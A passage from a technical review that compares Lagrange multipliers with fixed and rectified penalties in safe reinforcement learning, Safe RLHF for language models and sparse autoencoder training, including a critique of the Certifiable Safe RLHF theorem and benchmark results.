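| TD3 | 75.3%, 42.6 | 73.3%, 41.6 | 71.2%, 39.7 |

ADRC helped a great deal with PPO and TRPO, which learn only from fresh experience, and very little with DDPG and TD3, which reuse stored experience. In eleven of the twelve combinations, the average cost over training was above the limit. The runs also varied widely. With PPO, the violation rate under ADRC was 47.1%, with a spread of 21.6 percentage points over five random seeds. Zhang and colleagues report reductions of up to 74% in violation rates across all their tasks, but they give conflicting figures for one task, CarPush, under three of the four algorithms.

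Some of the extra safety came from keeping the average cost well below the limit. On a hopping robot trained with TRPO, ADRC cut the violation rate from 39.3% to 0.9%, but the average cost fell from 24.4 to 12.0, less than half the limit, and the reward fell by 25%. With PPO, the reward fell by 15%. On a swimming robot trained with TRPO, however, the final policy earned more reward than under PID and exceeded the limit in 12% of episodes, down from 38%.

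### What the theory guarantees

Adjusting a single coefficient can find the constrained optimum only if some value of the coefficient leads there. For each value, an agent could in principle find the policy with the highest combined score, which is the reward plus the coefficient times the unused budget. This highest score is never lower than the best reward available within the budget. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest of these scores, over all values of the coefficient, and the best reward within the budget. A non-convex problem can have a positive gap.

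*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the duality gap is zero for a constrained Markov decision process, even though the problem isn't convex in the policy. The proof describes each policy by how often it leads the agent to each state and action. Total reward and total cost are weighted sums of these frequencies, and any mixture of two achievable sets of frequencies is also achievable, so the problem is convex in the frequencies. The theorem requires bounded rewards and costs, and at least one policy that is strictly inside every limit.

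The gap isn't zero in every variant. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example with a positive gap, in which the environment's transition probabilities are known only to lie within a range. The gap closes when the range shrinks to a single value. Neural network policies also have a gap, which Paternain and colleagues bound by a multiple of the network's approximation error. This bound grows with the multiplier, and a discount factor of 0.99 contributes a factor of 100. They say that using a sufficiently flexible network loses "almost" nothing, but they concede that most policies in the literature aren't that flexible, because their networks output only the mean and sometimes the variance of the action distribution.

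Even when the gap is zero, the right multiplier doesn't always pick out a feasible policy. Constrained problems can therefore be harder than they first appear, since *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) observes that a zero gap appears to make them no harder than ordinary ones, apart from finding the multipliers. Paternain and colleagues test their method on an agent that can reach its goal by a short, unsafe bridge or a longer, safe one, and that must avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. Suppose the short route earns 10 and the long one 8. The best permitted policy takes the unsafe bridge 1% of the time and earns 8.02 on average. The matching multiplier is 2, and the best combined score at that multiplier is also 8.02, so the gap is zero. But at that multiplier both bridges score the same, so always taking the unsafe bridge ties with the correct policy.

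If the agent fully optimises its policy before each multiplier update, it never settles on the 1% mixture. It always takes the unsafe bridge when the multiplier is below 2, exceeding the limit by 0.99, and always takes the safe one when the multiplier is above 2, staying under the limit by 0.01. The agent therefore spends about one round on the unsafe bridge for every 99 on the safe one. Its average over training meets the budget, but a developer who stops training at the wrong moment gets an agent that always takes the unsafe bridge.

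This example is extreme, but guarantees for Lagrangian methods often have the same averaged form. The reason is visible in the update rule. The multiplier grows by at least the step size times the excess, so the average excess over training can't be larger than

(final multiplier − starting multiplier) / (step size × number of updates).

If the multiplier goes from 0 to 2 over 1,000 updates with a step size of 0.035, the average cost over those updates is at most 0.06 above the limit, but the final policy could still have a cost of 40. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the long-run average excess in a simplified model of training, and they say they don't claim that individual episodes are safe. The convergence theorem of Paternain and colleagues covers the combined score, which would be 8.02 in the bridge example, and doesn't bound the final policy's cost. A developer can make an averaged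 guarantee apply to the deployed system by saving every policy and picking one at random for each episode, but most developers want to release a single model. Researchers have begun to prove results about the final policy for language models.

The proofs also require the policy to learn much faster than the multiplier changes. Paternain and colleagues assume that the agent nearly finds the best policy for the current multiplier before each update. They note that this can take too much computation, and that proofs for less demanding algorithms treat the multiplier as almost constant while the policy learns. Stooke and colleagues point out that a slow multiplier may let many unsafe policies through before the penalty takes full effect. With a step size of 0.0035 in the earlier table, the run would have to accumulate about 286 units of excess to reach a multiplier of 1.0, ten times as many as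 before. The delay matters little if training takes place in a simulator and only the final model counts, but a robot learning in a real factory would do damage during training.

### When no policy can meet the budget

If the lowest cost any policy can achieve is 28 and the limit is 25, every update adds at least 0.105 to the multiplier. The multiplier passes 100 within about 950 updates and keeps growing. This agrees with the theory, in which an infeasible problem has an infinite multiplier.

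A multiplier that climbs steadily while the cost stays flat is a useful warning, because the larger coefficients it has already reached haven't lowered the cost. With a fixed penalty, the developer can also see that the cost is over 25, but can't tell whether a larger coefficient would have fixed it.

A growing multiplier can falsely warn that a requirement is unachievable. In *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) trained robots to succeed at a task with as little effort as possible. An untrained robot can't yet do the task, so the multiplier grows even though the requirement is achievable, and it can become large enough to destabilise learning. The coding models that missed a budget of zero clarifying questions are another case, since they could have met it by asking none.

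Developers usually protect the model from a runaway multiplier by dividing the whole objective by 1 + λ, as Stooke and colleagues and SafePO do. The reward then has a weight of 39% at a multiplier of 1.575 and about 1% at 100, so an agent with an impossible budget nearly ignores its task. Many developers also cap the multiplier. Bohez and colleagues restrict it to a range and start it at the maximum, and Zhang and colleagues cap theirs at 100 for PID and ADRC. A multiplier that stays at its cap acts as a fixed penalty, and it no longer shows the steady climb that would have indicated an impossible budget.

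A budget of exactly zero causes similar trouble even when a policy can meet it. Cost can't be negative, so no policy can be strictly below the limit and the zero-gap theorem doesn't apply. The plain multiplier can never decrease, because the cost is never below the budget. A developer who wants no collisions can set a small positive limit, which allows a few, or build the rule into the agent's available actions.

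### The settings that remain

A Lagrangian method replaces the penalty coefficient with settings of its own, and the more stable versions have more of them.

| Method | Main settings besides the budget |
|---|---|
| Plain multiplier | Step size, starting value |
| Augmented Lagrangian | Step size, starting value, strength of the squared term |
| PID (Stooke and colleagues) | Three gains, smoothing for noisy costs, delay for measuring the rise in cost |
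| Paused integral (Peng and colleagues) | Two gains, two thresholds, reduced rate between them |
| ADRC (Zhang and colleagues) | Two gains, speed of the sliding target, smoothing, cap |

OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a guide to another library, warns users that even the plain version is sensitive to its settings. A large starting coefficient or step size can leave the agent with little reward, while a small one can leave it over the cost limit. Different tasks also need different values. This is less encouraging than the small classification experiment, in which fifteen of twenty step sizes hit their target. Reinforcement learning measures cost from a limited number of noisy episodes, and the agent's behaviour changes the data it learns from.

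The settings can also fail to transfer for the same reason a penalty coefficient can. If a developer multiplies every reward by 10, the best policy stays the same, but the correct multiplier becomes ten times larger, and the gains must also be ten times larger to reproduce the same training run. Stooke and colleagues tuned their gains by hand, but they largely removed the dependence on reward scale by rescaling the cost gradient to match the size of the reward gradient. Learning was then nearly identical when they scaled the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10. Developers who steer a language model's KL divergence towards a target use a similar controller and also have to choose its gain.

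Zhang and colleagues compute their observer's gain automatically from the measured costs, which they present as a way to avoid manual tuning. In their own tests, though, the other settings still made a large difference. On RacecarGoal with PPO, they tried values of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for the gain on the current error. All three beat the PID and plain multipliers, which they count as robustness. But with the limit fixed at 25, the average cost over training was 15.4, 21.2 and 39.9, respectively. These averages include the early episodes, so the final policies' costs may have been closer together. A benchmark of 2,480 training runs gives a broader test of whether agents stay under their limits.

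## The case for penalties

A fixed penalty coefficient stays the same throughout training, so it can't lag, oscillate or grow out of control. Penalties also suit quantities that have no natural limit. But a good coefficient is hard to find, and sometimes none exists. A rectified penalty, which applies only above a budget, avoids some of these faults, and one group has used it to train a language model with what they call certifiable safety.

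### One loss and standard tools

Ramirez and colleagues argue for constraints, but they also explain why penalties are popular. A penalty turns the problem into minimising a single number, which any standard optimiser can do. The weighted sum only has to be differentiable, and one backward pass through the network gives its gradient. Ramirez and colleagues concede that moderate tuning often gives an acceptable result, and that a developer may reasonably prefer a familiar method to a specialised one.

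Penalties save little training time. In the timings of Ramirez and colleagues, constrained training took about 5% longer on the 70% classification task and less than 2% longer on the gate-closing task. A stronger argument for fixed penalties is that the loss function stays the same throughout training, so a developer can compare the total loss at any two points. With a multiplier, the total can rise because the model has got worse or only because the multiplier has grown. An impossible budget also can't drive up a fixed coefficient, so the main task keeps its weight.

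Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say that Lagrangian methods are hard to use because they are sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and learning rate. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, make a similar criticism, but they also say that penalty coefficients need careful tuning and often have to be large, and that a poor choice leads to an overcautious policy or persistent violations. Their method keeps the multiplier and adds a squared penalty on any cost above the limit. They weaken this penalty where the cost is very sensitive to the policy's parameters, since a strong correction there would overshoot.

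Penalties are also a better fit when the developer has a preference rather than a requirement. For example, many developers discourage large network weights because networks that have them tend to do worse on new data, but nobody has a reason to accept a total weight of 100 and reject 101. Ramirez and colleagues agree and extend the point to proxies with no clear threshold.

### When fixing a price beats fixing an amount

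*Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) gives a general economic theory of this choice. It considers a regulator who wants cleaner air but doesn't know exactly what it will cost firms. The regulator can order a certain amount of cleaning or pay a fixed price for each unit, which works like a tax on pollution. If the regulator knew the costs, either method could give the best result. When the costs are uncertain, a fixed price sets the cost of the last unit of cleaning and lets the amount vary, while a fixed amount does the reverse.

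Weitzman measures the advantage of prices over quantities as

Δ = σ² · (C − B) / (2C²).

C is how steeply the marginal cost of cleaning rises, B is how steeply its marginal benefit falls, and σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost. Prices are better when C is larger than B, and quantities are better when B is larger. A larger σ² increases the loss from choosing the wrong method but doesn't change which one is better.

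Holding a quantity x down in training increases the loss but avoids some harm. Suppose the loss is (x − 3)² or (x − 5)² with equal probability, and the developer must choose a coefficient or a budget before knowing which. A penalty of 4x gives x = 1 or x = 3, with a loss of 4 either way. A budget of 2 gives x = 2, with a loss of 1 or 9. The table adds three possible kinds of harm to the loss. In every row, the best coefficient is 4 and the best budget is 2.

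| Harm done by x | Slope of marginal harm | Average loss plus harm, penalty 4x | Average loss plus harm, x ≤ 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 0 | 12 | 13 |
| x² | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2(x − 1)² above x = 1, otherwise none | 4 | 8 | 7 |

The marginal loss has a slope of 2, so the penalty and the budget tie when the marginal harm also has a slope of 2. If every unit of x does the same harm, the penalty is better because it lets x rise when holding it down would cause a large loss. If the marginal harm is steeper than 2, the budget is better because the penalty occasionally lets x reach 3, which does too much damage.

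The theory therefore supports budgets for harms with a threshold. Weitzman's examples are the pollution level at which a river becomes unfit for swimming and an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering the flights directly may be inefficient, but offering a price might bring too few planes, which would be a disaster. Climate change is the opposite case. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, explains that the damage comes from the total carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, and emissions over five or ten years are a tiny part of that total. Each extra tonne in that period does about the same harm, so economists who model this accumulation strongly favour a tax.

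Prices also fail worse than quantity limits in extreme cases. When marginal cost is nearly flat, a small error in the price causes a large error in the quantity. Something similar happened with the ResNet18 image classifier, where the share of open gates barely responded to the penalty coefficient and then suddenly dropped.

Only part of the theory applies to training. The theory requires convexity, and Weitzman notes that without convexity there may be no price that produces the desired amount, as in the cosine example. He also says that the comparison is irrelevant if the planner can keep adjusting the price or the amount. A developer who can retrain until x reaches the desired value is close to that position, so the result matters most when a coefficient or budget is reused on a new model without retuning. Using a Lagrange multiplier counts here as fixing the amount, even though the multiplier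 resembles a price, because training revises it until the quantity meets the budget.

The formula also requires harm and loss to be in the same units, and a developer rarely knows how much loss should count as equal to the harm of a jailbreak. Uncertainty about the harm doesn't affect the comparison if it is independent of uncertainty about the cost. But if marginal harm and marginal cost tend to be high together, the case for fixed limits gets stronger. This could happen if an unsafe shortcut raises performance most in the models that can do the most damage with it, because a penalty would then allow the most unsafe behaviour in those models.

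A regulator can also combine the two methods. Weitzman (2018) points out that a price with a floor and a ceiling on the amount can't do worse than either method alone, because each is a special case of the combination. A rectified penalty is a simple combination for training. It is zero up to the budget and increases by a fixed amount for each unit above it.

### Penalties on the excess

For a budget b, the rectified problem is

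minimise f(x) + c · max(0, g(x) − b).

This form already contains a budget, unlike an ordinary penalty. Researchers call it exact if some finite coefficient makes its solutions the same as those of the constrained problem. The cosine example, where no ordinary penalty works, shows how this can happen. The rectified loss is

cos x + c · max(0, sin x − ε), with x between 0 and π/2.

Below the limit there is no penalty, and cos x falls as x rises, so the best point on that side is the limit itself, x* = arcsin ε. The loss there is √(1 − ε²). Above the limit the curve is an arch, so its lowest point is at one end, either x* or π/2. At π/2 the loss is c(1 − ε). So x* is the best point overall when c(1 − ε) is greater than √(1 − ε²), which means

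c > √((1 + ε) / (1 − ε)).

For a budget of 0.5 the threshold is √3 (about 1.73), so the developer needs only a large enough coefficient, rather than an exact one. The same is true of the loss (x − 5)² with a limit of 1, where any coefficient of 8 or more on the rectified penalty gives x = 1.

In the bridge example, rectification also breaks the tie between always taking the unsafe bridge and the correct policy of taking it 1% of the time. With a rectified penalty and a coefficient of 3, always taking the unsafe bridge scores 10 − 3 × 0.99, or 7.03, and always taking the safe bridge scores 8. The 1% policy scores 8.02 and is the only optimum.

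Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties on violations from their criticism, so there is less disagreement here than the papers' titles suggest. But three problems remain.

Training with a penalty may not find the minimum. In the cosine example with c = 2, the loss peaks at about 63 degrees. A run that starts at 70 degrees therefore moves to 90, where the loss is 1, even though the loss at 30 degrees is 0.87. Raising the coefficient to 10 moves the peak to 84 degrees, but no finite coefficient removes the trap at 90 degrees, because the penalty's slope is zero there.

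The developer also doesn't know how large the coefficient must be. For constrained policy optimisation, Zhang and colleagues prove that their rectified penalty problem has the same solutions as the constrained one if the coefficient is at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier. A coefficient that large isn't enough for every non-convex problem. In the cosine example, the multiplier is 0.58, but a coefficient of 1 still leaves the minimum at 90 degrees.

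A very large coefficient carries its own risk. The method estimates how a new policy will behave from situations the old policy encountered, and Zhang and colleagues show that the worst-case error from this grows in proportion to the coefficient. They reduce the need for tuning by rescaling rewards and costs to a standard range, and report that one fixed coefficient then gives good results across tasks. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) also uses a fixed coefficient, set to 5, although the largest multiplier was too hard to estimate. If 5 is too small, the penalty isn't exact, and the method relies on a later stage to correct the agent's actions.

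The third problem is noise. A rectified penalty depends on whether the model is over the limit, which training has to estimate from samples. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) explains that estimating the excess and its gradient separately biases the update. Suppose an agent's true cost is 23, the limit is 25, and batch estimates are 19 half the time and 27 the other half. The average measured excess is then 1 when the true excess is zero, so the agent ends up more cautious than the budget requires.

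Smoother penalties make the change at the limit less abrupt. A squared penalty is smooth, but its solution lies above an active limit. For the loss (x − 3)² and the limit x ≤ 1, adding 4 times the squared excess gives x = 1.4, and adding 100 times gives x = 1.02. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the agent a small bonus for staying under the limit. The bonus levels off as the agent moves further below the limit, because a bonus that kept growing could make the agent too cautious to reach its goal.

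### Certifiable Safe-RLHF

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) apply a rectified penalty to a language model. They start from Safe RLHF, which trains a model to be helpful and uses a Lagrange multiplier to limit its average harmfulness. They object that the multiplier needs extensive tuning and makes training unstable. They add that, as in the bridge example, its guarantees hold only on average over training, so obtaining them would require averaging the parameters of many versions of a large model. They also claim that developers must tune the multiplier for individual prompts, which is harder to accept because the Safe RLHF problem they describe has one limit on average harmfulness and one multiplier.

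Their replacement is

maximise average reward − c · max(0, average cost − d),

where d is the limit and c is fixed. The reward model scores helpfulness and the cost model scores harm. In each batch of responses, training measures the average cost. If it is above d, the update includes the cost gradient with weight c, and otherwise it leaves that gradient out. The full training loss also has a KL penalty and a term that keeps the model close to its supervised training data.

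Pandit and colleagues also replace the cost model. The Safe RLHF version learns partly from judgments of which of two responses is more harmful. They argue that this can push a safe response into the unsafe range if it often loses to even safer ones, and that alarming words affect the old model's scores. In one example, a user asked how to get government data by social engineering, and the response refused, calling this "dangerous and unethical". The old model gave the refusal a cost of 0.70, which counts as unsafe, while the new one gave it 0.35.

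The new cost model is a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters. Pandit and colleagues retrained its last six layers to estimate the probability that a response is unsafe. They built a dataset of about 3,680 prompts and responses labeled safe or unsafe, and used 2,500 for training. The model correctly classified 98% of a held-out set of only 48 examples.

### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 4.1 applies to a model that is optimal for the penalised objective when every reward is between −R and R. If c is at least R/ε, the model's average cost is at most d + ε, and its average reward is at least as high as that of the best model within the limit. The reward claim is easy to satisfy because the penalised model may go slightly over the limit to get more reward.

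The constant in the cost bound is too small. If the average cost is above d + ε, the penalised score is below R − cε, which is at most zero. The proof's contradiction depends on the best feasible model scoring at least zero, but that model may score below zero because rewards can be negative.

The theorem's penalty coefficient, R/ε, is too small when rewards range from −R to R. Suppose R is 1, the cost limit is 0 and ε is 0.8, which gives a coefficient of 1.25. A safe answer has reward −1 and cost 0, and a harmful answer has reward 1 and cost 1. Always giving the harmful answer scores 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which is higher than the safe answer's −1, but its average cost of 1 exceeds the theorem's bound of 0.8. Because two rewards can differ by 2R, the coefficient should be at least 2R/ε. In this example that is 2.5, which lowers the harmful answer's score to −1.5, below the safe answer's. R/ε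 is correct if rewards range from 0 to R.

Doubling a constant is an easy fix, but the "certifiable" claim has larger problems. The theorem assumes that training finds the global optimum, which nobody can check for a language model. It omits the KL and supervised terms in the real training loss. It also bounds only the average cost, as scored by the cost model, so individual responses can be far over the limit.

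Pandit and colleagues also train with a moderate coefficient of 20 rather than the one the bound requires. Their settings cap scores at 50. If rewards could range from −50 to 50, the corrected bound would allow an average excess of 5, even though costs run only from 0 to 1. Reducing the allowed excess to 0.1 would take a coefficient of 1,000. If rewards stayed between −1 and 1, a coefficient of 20 would achieve the same limit, so a certificate would need to establish the reward range.

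The listed limits of −0.4 and −0.5 are stranger, because the cost model outputs a probability, which can't be negative. If training used that probability, every batch was over the limit, so the penalty never switched off and the method was an ordinary fixed penalty of 20 per unit of cost. The limits would make sense if training used the cost model's raw score before it was converted to a probability, since a raw score of −0.4 corresponds to a probability of about 0.40.

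The theorem's idea works better when the model chooses among finished answers. Pandit and colleagues sample several responses to a prompt and pick the one with the highest reward minus c times its excess cost. If at least one candidate is within the limit and c is large enough, the chosen response is at most ε over. This guarantee applies to each prompt and doesn't depend on training, because a computer can find the best of ten candidates exactly. With ten candidates, more than 90% of responses were safe, compared with about 60% for Safe RLHF. But a developer could get a stricter guarantee without any coefficient by discarding every candidate over the limit and choosing the most helpful of the rest.

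### How much the penalty helped

Pandit and colleagues compared a coefficient that varied between 3 and 10 with one fixed at 30. Nearly half of the responses to jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) scored as safe with the varying coefficient. All of them did with the fixed one, but many responses became much less helpful. They present the method as needing no tuning of the coefficient, yet they list among its limitations that the choice of coefficient depends on the task.

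The loss of helpfulness is also a sign that the penalty wasn't acting as an exact penalty. Once an exact penalty is large enough, increasing it doesn't change the optimum, so it shouldn't reduce reward any further. A fixed penalty that always applies would lower reward more as it grows, which fits the negative limits. Noisy batches or imperfect training could also explain the loss.

On 100 prompts, the new cost model classified 92 of the new method's responses as safe, compared with 76 of Safe RLHF's. Human reviewers confirmed that 90 and 73 of these were safe, and rated 87 and 69 as both safe and helpful. On a separate set of 120 jailbreak prompts, 106 of the new method's responses were scored as safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's. That gap probably overstates the new method's advantage, because the scores came from the cost model used to train it.

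The best evidence comes from JailbreakBench, an outside set of 200 jailbreak prompts. Pandit and colleagues trained a model with each combination of cost model and objective. Human evaluators and WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, then judged one response per prompt.

| Cost model | Objective | Safe (human) | Safe and helpful (human) | Safe (WildGuard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Lagrange multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
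| Safe RLHF | Rectified penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| New | Lagrange multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| New | Rectified penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

Switching from the multiplier to the penalty raised the human safety ratings by 10.5 percentage points with the old cost model and 20.5 with the new one. Switching to the new cost model raised them by 14 points with the multiplier and 24 with the penalty. The new cost model, which measures harm better, therefore helped somewhat more than the penalty did.

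The penalty's gain is evidence for fixed coefficients, since helpfulness rose along with safety. But the experiment doesn't separate the form of the penalty from its strength. A coefficient of 20 may have pushed harder against harm than the multiplier did, and a Lagrangian run with a tighter limit might have closed some of the gap. The percentages also count safe responses, so they don't show whether any of the four models kept its average cost within the limit.

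## Sparsity in dictionaries: setting the count or tuning the penalty

Developers can count the active features in a sparse autoencoder (SAE), so they can easily check whether training produced the number they wanted. They can fix that number in advance or tune a penalty until training produces it. Researchers have tried both methods on the same models.

### What an L1 coefficient controls

Let λ be the coefficient on L1, the summed activations, in the original SAE loss. Suppose the dictionary entries are orthonormal, which means they all have length one and are at right angles to each other. Each feature then affects the loss separately. If a feature has true strength a and the SAE gives it activation f, it adds

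(a − f)² + λf

to the loss. This is smallest at f = a − λ/2, or at zero if a is less than λ/2. The penalty therefore subtracts λ/2 from every activation and removes any feature weaker than that.

The table compares an L1 penalty with a coefficient of 2, TopK (which keeps the k largest activations), and a penalty of 2 for each active feature. It shows the result of each for an input with four features and for the same input at twice the strength.

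| True strengths | L1 coefficient of 2 | TopK with k = 2 | Charge of 2 per active feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0.5 | 4, 2, 0, 0 | 5, 3, 0, 0 | 5, 3, 0, 0 |
| 10, 6, 2, 1 | 9, 5, 1, 0 | 10, 6, 0, 0 | 10, 6, 2, 0 |

The L1 penalty has two faults here. It shrinks the features it keeps, and the weaker ones lose a larger share. The 5 loses a fifth and the 3 loses a third. It also keeps two features in the first row and three in the second with the same coefficient. The coefficient sets the penalty per unit of activation, and the number of features that reduce the error by more than their penalty depends on the input. A coefficient of 5 would keep two features in both rows, but the developer would have to know both inputs to choose it, and it would shrink each kept activation by 2.5.

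Training can also reduce the L1 penalty without making the activations sparser. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains that scaling activations down and dictionary entries up by the same factor lowers L1 without changing the reconstruction or L0 (the number of active features). Developers usually prevent this by fixing the length of every dictionary entry at one.

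### TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU

TopK has the strongest kind of hard limit because it applies to every input, during training and afterwards. In the table, it keeps exactly two features both times and doesn't shrink them.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced BatchTopK, the variant that limits only the average count over a batch. If the two inputs in the table form a batch and k is 1, BatchTopK keeps the two largest activations in the batch. Both of these, 10 and 6, belong to the stronger input, so the weaker input keeps none. On real data, their SAE used a single feature for some inputs and more than 80 for others, though the batch average in training was still exactly k. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), which applies BatchTopK to a model that generates molecules, includes automated tests that the batch average equals k.

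After training, the features active on one input shouldn't depend on which other inputs are in its batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the selection with a fixed threshold, estimated by averaging the smallest activation kept in each of several batches. This threshold doesn't enforce the average number of active features per input. If the threshold is 3 and an input has strengths of 5, 3.5, 1 and 0.5, two features pass. If a new kind of text makes all four strengths four times larger, three pass.

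JumpReLU, the method of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, doesn't limit the number of active features at any stage. Each feature has its own learned threshold. Activations below it become zero, and those above it pass through unchanged. The loss penalises L0 directly by adding λ for every active feature. With an orthonormal dictionary, keeping a feature of strength a removes a² of squared error, so it lowers the loss only if a² is larger than λ. For λ = 2, the best threshold is √2, or about 1.41, which is why the last column of the table keeps two features in the first row and three in the second. Penalising the count instead of L1 avoids shrinkage, but λ still doesn't determine the count.

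A count has no slope for training to follow, but the average count over many inputs changes smoothly as a threshold moves. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore use the slope of this average, which they estimate from the activations within a narrow window around the threshold.

| Method | What the developer sets | Limit during training | Limit in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | k | At most k features on every input | At most k features on every input |
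| BatchTopK | k | Average of k over each batch | None, only a fixed threshold |
| JumpReLU | Charge per active feature | None | None, only learned thresholds |
| L1 | Charge per unit of activation | None | None |

*Priors in Time* (2025) relates two of these methods to Lagrange multipliers. TopK in effect has a separate multiplier for each input, while BatchTopK has one for the whole batch. In the example, any penalty per feature between 1 and 9 keeps exactly two features in the first row, and any penalty between 4 and 36 does so in the second. TopK keeps two in each row without anyone having to find a penalty in either range.

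### OpenAI's reasons for TopK

TopK dates from 2013, but it became a standard choice for language models after *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, in which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI gave four reasons to prefer it to L1. It avoids shrinkage, and it sets L0 directly, which makes models easier to compare and new designs quicker to try. It also reconstructed activations more accurately than L1 at the same L0, and the margin grew with the size of the dictionary. Finally, it sets small activations to zero, so the inputs that activate a feature are more likely to have something in common.

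They tested the last point with automatically generated explanations, simple text patterns meant to predict when a feature is active. At a similar L0, the patterns for TopK features matched more than 1.5 times as large a share of the feature's activations as the patterns for L1 features did, and were only slightly less precise.

Penalties also make it harder to compare methods at the same L0. When Gao and colleagues compared methods at an L0 of 128, they could set that value only for TopK, so they had to estimate the other results by interpolating between runs with different L0s. Bussmann and colleagues say the JumpReLU evaluation had a similar problem, because Rajamanoharan and colleagues picked the SAEs from their sweep that came closest to each desired L0 and ended up comparing SAEs with significantly different sparsity.

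The largest TopK SAE had 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. When Gao and colleagues replaced those activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4's predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with 10% of its compute. Setting an exact limit on the number of active features therefore didn't prevent a large loss of information.

### The counts that coefficients produce

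*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal's July 2026 audit, compares L1 with TopK on a small artificial model whose true features are known. The model has only 8 dimensions for 32 features, so it represents 22 of them well and drops the other 10. Bal trained SAEs with 128 dictionary entries on the model's activations, using three random seeds for each setting. An SAE recovers a feature if one of its dictionary entries points in nearly the same direction as that feature.

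| Setting | L0 obtained | Reconstruction error | Share of the 22 features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, coefficient 0.003 | 14.68 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| L1, coefficient 0.01 | 10.69 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| L1, coefficient 0.03 | 7.90 | 0.0052 | 27% |
| L1, coefficient 0.1 | 4.42 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.92 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| TopK, k = 9 | 8.99 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| TopK, k = 6 | 6.00 | 0.0017 | 53% |
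| TopK, k = 4 | 4.00 | 0.0106 | 100% |

With TopK, the number of active features equals k, except for a small shortfall at k = 13. The SAE also sets negative activations to zero, and sometimes fewer than 13 are positive, so k is strictly a maximum. With L1, raising the coefficient 33-fold reduced L0 by a factor of only 3.3, and L0 also varied between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.7 features. A developer who wanted nine active features would know only that the coefficient should be between 0.01 and 0.03.

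TopK also had a much lower reconstruction error at moderate L0s. Its advantage in recovering features is less clear. Above an L0 of about 9, both methods recovered few features. But when Bal retrained the SAE with k = 13, using settings that make the arithmetic repeatable, it recovered 18 of the 22 features instead of the two or three implied by the table. The SAE with k = 4 recovered all 22 both times.

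Bal measured shrinkage with a test from Gao and colleagues, which keeps the same features active on each input but re-optimises their strengths to reduce the reconstruction error. If a penalty has pushed the strengths down, they should rise. At an L0 of about 4, they rose by 22.5% on average with L1 and changed by only −0.05% with TopK. The error fell by 91% with L1 and by 65% with TopK, so TopK's strengths were also far from optimal, but they weren't biased in one direction. L1's bias matters to anyone who raises an alarm when a feature exceeds a certain strength, because the feature will look weaker than it is.

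Coefficients also don't carry over between language models. To get JumpReLU SAEs with L0s of about 16, 32 and 64, Bussmann and colleagues used coefficients of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 Small, and 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma 2 2B. The Gemma coefficient is five times the GPT-2 one at an L0 of 16 but only 1.25 times at 64, so no single scaling factor converts one set into the other. Rajamanoharan and colleagues rescale every model's activations to the same average size, which they say helps settings transfer. This would remove the effect of doubling the inputs in the worked example, but not differences in how many strong features a typical input has.

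The same problem occurs with sparse weights. *Adaptive Regularization for Sparsity Control in Bregman-Based Optimizers* (2026) shows that networks can reach the same final sparsity with coefficients that differ by a factor of 400.

### Adjusting the penalty to reach a target

A developer can keep the penalty and still aim for a particular count. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried replacing the charge per feature with

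λ · (L0 / target − 1)²,

which penalises an SAE for having too few active features as well as too many. With λ set to 1, their SAEs ended up close to their targets. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) uses a similar penalty, and its L0 is also "close to, but not exactly at" the target. Some error is expected from any squared penalty.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues apply the squared penalty to each input, while *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* applies it to the average feature count. Suppose the target is 50 and half the inputs use 10 features while the rest use 90. The penalty on the average is zero, but the penalty on each input is 0.64λ. The per-input penalty therefore discourages the variation that BatchTopK is designed to allow.

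Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, adjust the coefficient during training instead. They needed SAEs of different types with the same L0 so that they could compare them fairly, and they say the relationship between coefficient and L0 is nonlinear and differs between models. Their controller multiplies the coefficient by a number m and works as follows:

1. Measure L0 on the current batch and update a running average.
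2. If the average is above the target, raise m by a small percentage. If it is below, lower m.
3. Make the change 100 times smaller if L0 is already moving towards the target.

This is a form of integral control, like the plain Lagrange multiplier. The third step reduces overshoot. If the target is 25 and L0 is 50, m grows by 0.03% per batch and doubles in about 2,300 batches, out of roughly 195,000 in a full run. If L0 is 25.25, m grows by 0.003% per batch, or less if L0 is already falling. Because the changes are percentages, they don't depend on the units of the coefficient. But m must stay between 0.01 and 100, so the developer's starting coefficient has to be within a factor of 100 of the right one.

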